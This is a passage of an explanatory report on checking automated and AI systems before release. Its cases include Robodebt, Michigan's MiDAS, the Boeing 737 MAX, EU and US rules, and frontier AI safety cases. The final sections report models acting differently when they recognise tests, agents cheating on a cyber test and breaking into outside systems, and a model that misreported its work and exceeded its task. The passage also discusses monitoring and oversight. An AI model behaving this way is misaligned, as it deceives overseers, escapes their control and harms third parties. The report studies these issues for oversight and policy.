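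Compensation has taken even longer. The first settlement paid victims about $112 million in 2022. They appealed in 2024, and the government agreed to pay another $475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia says it expects the first fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments based on individual assessments from the middle of 2028, 13 years after Robodebt began. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme cost the government more than $2.4 billion, well above what the government had tried to collect.

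### Michigan's fraud detection system

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread wages evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. But MiDAS also accused people of fraud. It sent them a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and if they did not answer within ten days, it could rule that they had committed fraud without any official looking at the case.

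People accused of wrongly receiving benefits had to repay them and pay a penalty of four times the amount. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 therefore owed $5,000, plus interest at 12 percent a year. The agency took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some people went bankrupt.

The agency later reviewed its decisions from the system's first two years. It began with 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided alone, and found no fraud in 93 percent of them. In the full review, 85 percent of 40,195 fully automated accusations were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44 percent of those were wrong. Altogether, the agency had falsely accused about 44,000 people. In 2015, it stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

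### What checks before release could have found

Verification would not have stopped Robodebt. The program divided people's incomes as its designers intended, but the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. The specification was unlawful, so even a program that followed it perfectly would have broken the law. A lawyer found the problem by reading the specification.

MiDAS also failed mainly because of its specification. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which nobody can infer from an unanswered questionnaire or a mismatch between two records. The faults that researchers later identified in the sepsis program were in its choice of inputs and the labels used to measure success, and checking the code would not have revealed those either. For the recalled medical devices, the published categories do not show how many faults were coding errors. These cases fit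 Leveson's view that flawed requirements cause most software accidents, but the three best-known cases are not a fair sample, since their severity is why they became known.

The two benefit systems would have been easy to test before release. Showing that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving because deaths are rare, but MiDAS was wrong so often that a small sample would have been enough. If officials had investigated ten of its automated accusations, chosen at random, they would have had a 99% chance of finding at least six wrong. For Robodebt, they could have taken old cases in which staff had already collected payslips and compared the true debts with those calculated from average income. Requiring such a test would have delayed a sound system by a few weeks at most, so the argument that people die while a safe system is held back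 is weak here.

A rule aimed only at advanced AI would not have covered Robodebt or the Therac-25. Robodebt did not learn from data or predict anyone's future, so the objections to predictive decisions do not apply to it. It would have fallen into the lowest class on Tutt's scale of algorithms, along with the Therac-25.

### What the people involved could do

People took part in most of these decisions, but their power to correct the machine varied greatly:

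| System | Who was involved | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI breast screening | One or two radiologists for every scan | Read the scan themselves and reject the program's suggestion |
| Epic sepsis program | The nurses and doctors who received alerts | Examine the patient and dismiss a false alarm |
| Robodebt | Often only the person accused | Find old payslips, or appeal to a tribunal |
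| MiDAS, fully automated cases | Only the person accused | Answer the questionnaire in time, or appeal |
| MiDAS, other cases | Agency staff | Look at the case before the accusation |

The radiologists had the same scan as the program, were trained to read it and had the authority to decide. Hospital staff could also overrule the sepsis program when it raised a false alarm, but when it missed a patient, they got no alert and had to notice the illness themselves. Staff who relied on the program too much could therefore become less watchful and miss cases they used to catch.

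In Michigan, 44 percent of accusations were false when staff were involved, compared with 85 percent when they were not. The cases may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference. Even if it does, almost half of the accusations were still false when staff took part.

Some officials have no power to correct an automated result. Australia uses a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much help elderly people receive at home. In November 2026, the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research group, warned that the program often underestimates what people need and that the assessors who use it are not allowed to change a wrong result, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news agency report.

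The royal commission recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It also wanted agencies to publish their algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. More than three years later, Australia has no such law. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them, explain the reasons and let them ask for a review. The House of Representatives was still considering it in November.

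## Who does the checking, and who can refuse release

Robodebt, MiDAS and the first version of Epic's sepsis program all went into use without approval from an outside authority. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did certify the Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2017, but by March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Requiring proof of safety before release therefore protects people only if a competent examiner sees the evidence that matters and can refuse approval.

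### The software on the Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX is a version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, but with larger engines. In some conditions these engines pushed the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing addressed this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS acted on its own when a pilot was flying manually with the wing flaps retracted and the measured angle passed a threshold. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

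The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A false reading had also triggered MCAS on the aircraft's previous flight, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had told that crew to cut the power to the stabilizer, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log.

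On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. That crew did cut the power, but the nose was already so far down that holding it level took constant force. Flight data suggest the power was back on shortly before MCAS acted for the last time. All 157 people on board died.

### Why the danger got a low rating

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Regulators tolerate a major failure up to about once in 100,000 hours of flight, and a catastrophic one up to once in a billion. They also forbid any design in which a single fault could cause a catastrophic failure. Under the lower rating, Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor.

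The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. To test this, Boeing moved the stabilizer in a flight simulator as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the broken sensor. A false reading also makes the pilot's control column shake and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews on the real flights had to work out which of several alarms mattered. NTSB investigators found that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions.

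Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond to an unintended activation within four seconds. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to one in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and the rules did not require it to.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more control over the stabilizer at low speeds, reassessed the hazard and kept the same rating. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the change, FAA officials who did not know about it agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual.

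### Boeing's employees as the FAA's representatives

Under *delegated certification*, the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer check designs on its behalf. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the agency had delegated 87 percent of the 737 Max's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA first kept the review of MCAS for itself but later handed final approval back to Boeing.

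One of these employees asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016 one raised concerns about false sensor data and repeated activations but did not pass them on to the FAA. Another had agreed in 2013 to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

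Investigators disagree about how to explain the FAA's part in the failure. The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, blamed *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They described FAA managers overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour, although one of their main examples concerned lightning protection on a different aircraft. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the FAA's guidance did not properly cover new technology in old models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

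AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) describes how an international panel also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it. Insurance Journal (2019) adds that the panel thought the agency had assigned too few specialists to the new design. The evidence that the FAA lacked information and staff is more direct than the evidence that it knowingly gave in to Boeing over MCAS. But both explanations could be true, since an agency that relies on a company for information will find it hard to challenge that company.

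The FAA also acted slowly after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Passengers were safer after the second crash because other authorities could also ground the MAX. China, the European Union and Canada did so before the FAA, which followed on 13 March 2019.

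Approval failed badly in this case, but one case does not prove that delegation usually fails. The FAA had used delegation for decades, and even the inspector general, in a critical audit, credited it with an excellent safety record.

### The 2020 reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the act, the FAA may no longer delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond to the feature (House Transportation Committee, 2020). Since 2022 the agency has also had to approve each new company employee who acts on its behalf. According to the Office of Senator Cantwell, the FAA must assign its own safety advisers to these employees so they have a direct contact outside the company.

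The law also makes it illegal to put undue pressure on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The law repealed parts of a 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to delegate as fully as possible. In 2022 the agency began requiring manufacturers to investigate every allegation of interference and report the result, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. When the FAA cleared the redesigned MAX to fly again in November 2020, it had already judged the changes itself instead of delegating that decision to Boeing, HSToday reports.

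These changes address the mistakes made with MCAS, but Boeing still pays the people who check its designs. In a report on Boeing's factories, the Department of Transportation OIG (2024) found that weak oversight still limited the FAA's ability to find and resolve production problems, and that the agency still struggled to handle allegations of undue pressure. The inspector general also lists a 2021 recommendation as unfinished. It called for updating the rule for approving changed versions of older aircraft, and the MAX was approved as one of these.

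### Independence and access to information

| Arrangement | Example | What the checker sees | Who can refuse release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | American driving software | Whatever the maker knows | The maker |
| Delegated certification | Boeing's employees acting for the FAA | Much of what the maker knows | Those employees, or the FAA if it keeps the decision |
| Private certifier paid by the maker | European certifiers of medical devices | The files, tests and premises the maker has to show | The certifier |
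| Public regulator | The FDA, for new drugs | The maker's application, and what inspectors find | The regulator |

The people who know most about a machine are usually the least free to refuse its release. Self-certification is cheap, needs no outside experts and suits small firms, but it gives no independent person the power to stop a release. If the regulator delegates that power to the maker's experts, it can draw on their knowledge, but they risk their careers if they object. Small firms may not have enough qualified staff for the regulator to delegate to.

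Private certifiers work for a separate company, but the maker chooses and pays them, and a certifier known for refusing approval could lose customers. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists published an experiment in 2013 in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the method of payment, but it suggests that a private certifier can be much more honest if the maker does not control its income.

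Even an honest certifier can miss a manufacturer's fraud. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified the quality system of the French breast implant maker PIP, which secretly filled many implants with unapproved industrial silicone. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials exposed the fraud in 2010, and European law now requires unannounced visits.

A public regulator doesn't need to win customers, but it faces other pressures. Fees from industry pay for nearly half of the FDA's budget, and officials may hope to work for the companies they oversee. Officials also get more blame for approving a dangerous product than for refusing a useful one, which can push them towards false refusals. A regulator also needs specialists, and the makers can often pay them more. The FDA for algorithms that Tutt proposes would face this hiring problem from the start, and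 so would outside auditors of the companies that develop the most advanced AI.

### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires a *conformity assessment* before anyone may sell or use certain "high-risk" systems. The provider, usually the developer, must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. According to the National Law Review, the Act covers stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

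Despite the strict language, most stand-alone systems need no outside approval:

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Most stand-alone systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or score borrowers | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow official standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems that do not, or for which no standards exist | An outside body |
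| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often an outside body |

The outside body is usually a *notified body*, a certifier that a national government has authorised. It can refuse to issue a certificate. For biometric systems, it can examine the training data, run its own tests and, if nothing else is enough, inspect the model. For some police and immigration systems, a public authority does the checking instead.

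A provider that assesses its own system must keep the technical file and give it to the authorities on request. The authorities can fine the provider or order the system off the market, but no official has to read the file before release. The Act therefore gives supporters of approval before release much less than its reputation suggests. A provider may even decide that a system in one of the listed fields is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission's guidelines on this question were still a draft when the Act was amended in July 2026.

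Official standards are meant to turn phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into something engineers can test. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft, on how providers should manage quality, went out for public comment in October 2025, and the organisations were then aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. A provider that follows the finished standards can presume it meets the legal requirements they cover. Until the standards exist, an outside body has to check a biometric system, while the developer of a hiring program may interpret the law and check the program itself.

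In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, arguing that companies could not reasonably comply without standards. The resulting amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

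The delay makes job applicants and borrowers wait another 16 months for the protection, while companies go on using the systems. It also gives companies more time to release systems that nobody will have to assess, because the Act mostly exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. There is a reasonable case for the delay, because an assessment against vague requirements can easily become paperwork. But a shorter law could have required providers to test for known problems, such as different error rates between groups, while the standards were unfinished.

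Assessment costs weigh most on small companies. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000. At the higher figure, a company that used the system for 50 products would pay €6,600 per product, while a company with one product would pay the full €330,000. The Act requires certifiers to charge small firms lower fees, but that does not reduce the cost of preparing the evidence.

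Sending every high-risk system to an outside body would also require many more qualified people. When the EU tightened its rules for medical devices, it had too few certifiers to handle the applications, and in 2023 it extended the deadlines so that devices would not disappear from hospitals. Self-assessment avoids that queue, and it may be good enough for low-cost systems that are easy to test, if authorities inspect a random sample. The case for self-assessment is weaker for a program that decides who gets a job, because rejected applicants rarely learn enough to complain.

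### American agencies and their own AI

The US government has a different rule for the AI its own agencies use. *Memo 25-21* (M-25-21), issued in 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget in the Executive Office of the President, applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. In health care, this includes diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance, according to Mondaq.

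Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an assessment of its likely effects. If the supplier will not share the code or data, the agency can test the system by asking it questions and examining the answers. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who use it and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

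The memorandum gave agencies 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document their compliance. Since 3 April 2026 they have had to stop using any high-impact system that does not comply, unless an exception applies. This is a stronger default than the AI Act's rule for existing systems. The privacy association IAPP notes that much of the memorandum continues Biden administration policy. However, JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the memorandum replaced separate categories for rights and safety with one high-impact category.

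The exceptions are broad. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, renew it every year and normally publish a summary. These conditions still bind the Department of Homeland Security, despite its new power to waive its own AI policy. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer approves them and people can opt out where possible. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

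The same officer has to promote AI in the agency and decide when to waive its safeguards. The FAA had a similar double role, promoting and regulating aviation, until Congress removed promotion from its duties in 1996. The independent reviewer also works for the agency, and can record concerns but not block the system. An agency does not earn money by selling AI, so it has less reason than a manufacturer to overlook faults. But it may hope to save money, as the Australian government did with Robodebt.

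M-25-21, like other rules aimed only at advanced AI, would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt. The memo's definition of AI excludes programs "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and Robodebt's income averaging fits that description well.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many systems agencies had tested or switched off by late 2026. Agencies must publish yearly lists of their AI uses and summaries of their waivers, but they only have to be ready to report to the budget office on how they carried out the required practices. An agency can therefore comply without publishing any test results.

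## Whether general-purpose AI can be verified before release

An American agency can test a system under realistic conditions because it knows what the system is for. *General-purpose AI* is a model that people can use for many tasks its developer did not specify. The usual example is a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and can draft a letter, write software or comment on a rash. When connected to a web browser and other tools, it becomes an *agent* that can work on a task for hours. Developers of the most capable of these systems, called *frontier* models, include Google, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude).

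### Where ordinary testing falls short

Regulators can still check a product built on such a model. A company that uses one to renew prescriptions can specify which patients and drugs it covers and count its errors, as with any other medical software. But approval of that product would not address the use of the same model to break into a hospital's network, which isn't listed in any specification or excluded by any operating domain.

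The number of tests is less of an obstacle than it was for cars. Suppose a model answers 100 million requests a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in a million, or 100 a day. Showing that the rate is lower than that takes about 3 million tests without a dangerous answer, which computers can run quickly. But the test requests have to resemble what people will really ask, and nobody knows that in advance. Some users also look for failures on purpose. Once one of them publishes wording that gets round the safeguards, anyone can use it to cause a failure that used to be rare.

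A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5. Today's models are more capable and may do better. In the same year OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to consider a set of rules against deception before acting. Hidden rule-breaking in their tests fell from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

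If an agent completes 3,000 trials without a dangerous action, testers can normally be 95 percent confident that it acts dangerously in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. But if it recognised 2,700 of the trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 count, and testers can have the same confidence only that the rate is below 1 in 100. Testers do not usually know how many trials the agent recognised, so they cannot make this correction.

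The evidence also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, whereas the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening took almost five years.

A frontier model can do harm while developers are still testing it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had left test environments and entered outside organisations' systems. A rule that applied only to release would not have prevented either incident.

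Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, start too late. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, and much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo wants to do this earlier testing itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but OpenAI's experience supports it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who used a long-running model saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed. The company paused their access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access. This is a form of staged release, with the developer's own employees as the first users.

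### What a frontier safety case would have to argue

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three co-authors sorted the arguments for a frontier model's safety into four kinds:

| Argument | What the developer has to show | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to cause a catastrophe | Skilled testers cannot get it to perform the dangerous tasks | Better tools or prompts may bring out abilities the testers missed |
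| Safeguards would stop it | Monitoring and isolation hold even when a model tries to defeat them | The attacks in the test may be weaker than real ones |
| It would not try | It behaves well when it has the chance to do harm | It may have recognised the test |
| A trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe | The adviser's past judgements were sound | The adviser may share the model's faults |

The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but developers can no longer use it once models become capable enough. OpenAI decided in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of its scale for cyberattack ability, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and attack well-defended systems without human help. A safety case for GPT-6 Astra therefore has to rely on its safeguards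 and behaviour, for which the evidence is less direct.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) argues that most work on frontier safety cases has taken the name from engineering but left out much of the method. Its main criticism is that developers justify a model after they have built it. They typically argue that the model is safe to release because testers found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its design that reduced the danger. They also test whether it survives hitting a bird, but that test is one step among many.

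A safety case for the whole life of a model would start with a list of hazards before training begins. For each hazard, the developer would first try to remove it, then reduce whatever it could not remove, and record who had accepted the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues take the example of a model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Part of that ability comes from the training data, which is too large to clean completely. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests and add other safeguards, because that training is imperfect. Refusal training may also make the model more inclined to flatter users, a side effect that a named person has to accept. The safety case would need separate evidence from development, release and later monitoring.

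Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example in which test results support the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument for why those results are enough. They question other proposals that count only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, asking whether a model with the wrong goal becomes hazardous only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides.

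The criticism is partly about emphasis, since *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the works the critics discuss, already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. The comparison with engines is also limited, because developers of language models know much less than engine makers about which decisions make the product safer. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence that a language model is safe. Its developers need to test the finished product more than engine makers do, even though tests of language models are less reliable than tests of engines.

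Feakins and colleagues also have no convincing answer for the danger of human extinction. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing it, they write, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest applying the British rule that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. But if the possible harm is infinite, no precaution costs grossly more than it is worth, so the developer could never stop adding them. A regulator would have to set a maximum acceptable probability of such a disaster, and nobody has the data to calculate how probable it is for a particular model.

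### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI accepted part of this criticism in 2026. In August it paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its test environments, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier *reinforcement learning*, the stage at which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

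The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers should isolate the model, attack their own defences to find gaps, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. They should also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which training has to stop. The model's written reasoning should be hidden from the programs that score its work. Otherwise training could reward reasoning that merely looks innocent, and people who later check it for bad intentions would learn less.

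IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would also be judged on safety in their performance reviews. The veto would let more people stop a run, but all of them work for OpenAI and may gain from the model's success, like the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX for the FAA.

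An incident eight days earlier shows the importance of carrying out such rules. An agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had said that its teams should pause such activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

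By November OpenAI had extended the idea to its whole process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company also thinks frontier models should now be trained without live internet access.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published its guidelines, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its assigned task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said that a model that persists with difficult work is also more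 likely to press on when it should stop and ask.

This is good evidence that tests before release can find serious problems in a general-purpose model and that a developer will sometimes act on them. It is weaker evidence that companies can be left to decide what to release. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before, so it still had a leading product to sell. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base, so it gave up one version rather than the whole investment. Outsiders also cannot check what standard the model had to meet.

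GPT-6 Astra was a lenient standard for judging its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in at least one respect. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model attacked software suppliers without permission in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards, though OpenAI released it with safeguards in place. The institute also noted that the model may have acted differently because it realised the networks were simulated. That could have made its behaviour look better than it would be in real networks, or worse, since an agent that thinks nothing is real may take fewer precautions.

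### Who would decide

Proposals for checking frontier models differ mainly in whether anybody outside the company could refuse:

| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence | Could an outsider block the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's drug-style approval | A public regulator | The developer's proof of safety | Yes |
| Hassabis's standards body | The standards body and the company | A review of up to 30 days before release | Only if the body is given that power |
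| Amodei's proposed law | The government | Risk assessments and outside tests, from training onwards | Yes |
| OpenAI's common standards | Left open | Proof of adequate safeguards at each level of ability | Left open |
| White House accord | The company | Internal controls and an outside audit | No |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | The findings of outsiders who work inside it | No |

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, wants AI to go through an approval process modelled on drug regulation. But the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, and a general-purpose model has no single use to approve. A regulator would have to approve it only for named uses, which would remove much of its value, or check it against a list of dangers, which amounts to reviewing a safety case. Thalidomide reached American patients through a gap in the rules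 on experiments, and AI regulation would have a similar gap if it didn't cover internal testing and use.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body that would review a model for up to 30 days before release. That allows time for millions of automated tests while keeping up with the pace of new models. The review would still come after most of the internal use that worries Apollo. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027. Companies can do this without waiting for Congress, but they would be writing the rules for their own products.

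The US government already tests some models before release, under voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to make testing compulsory, and his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for a federal law. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* adds that the government could block models it judged unsafe. Companies would have to assess risks before they trained a model or used it internally, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

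OpenAI's leaders published a less specific plan within hours. Companies would prove that their safeguards were adequate before any model passed an agreed level of ability, but the plan leaves open who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The White House has so far preferred a voluntary accord, which the leading companies signed in September. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the accord encourages them to work with an outside auditor, and that President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing".

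Some politicians think none of this is enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", whatever its test results. Other people take the same position on autonomous weapons.

### Embedded evaluators and what they may publish

*Embedded evaluators* are outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. They can watch training, question employees and see how the company responds to warnings. They can learn most of what Boeing's delegated employees knew, and their careers depend less on the company. But they cannot stop a release, so their influence depends largely on what they are allowed to publish.

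Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over the reviews in early October 2026. Weeks earlier, Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach competitors. That danger is real, but details of how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and necessary for judging the risk.

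Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not seek to approve the whole text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts. That disclosure helps readers know that material is missing, but they cannot tell whether the missing material would have changed the conclusion.

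Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is less independent because Anthropic pays it for the work and the two companies run a joint business. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible but judges that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

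Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may become more cautious about talking to evaluators. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central fund could make them less dependent on the companies they evaluate.

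### What the law requires in December 2026

No law in the United States or the European Union requires approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. The EU comes closest to giving an authority the power to refuse a release. Its AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself, ordering a company to restrict or withdraw it, and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. These powers are separate from the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed.

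California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state can fine a company that breaks its own plan, but no official has to approve the plan first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under both the Californian and the European law. It applies mainly to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases.

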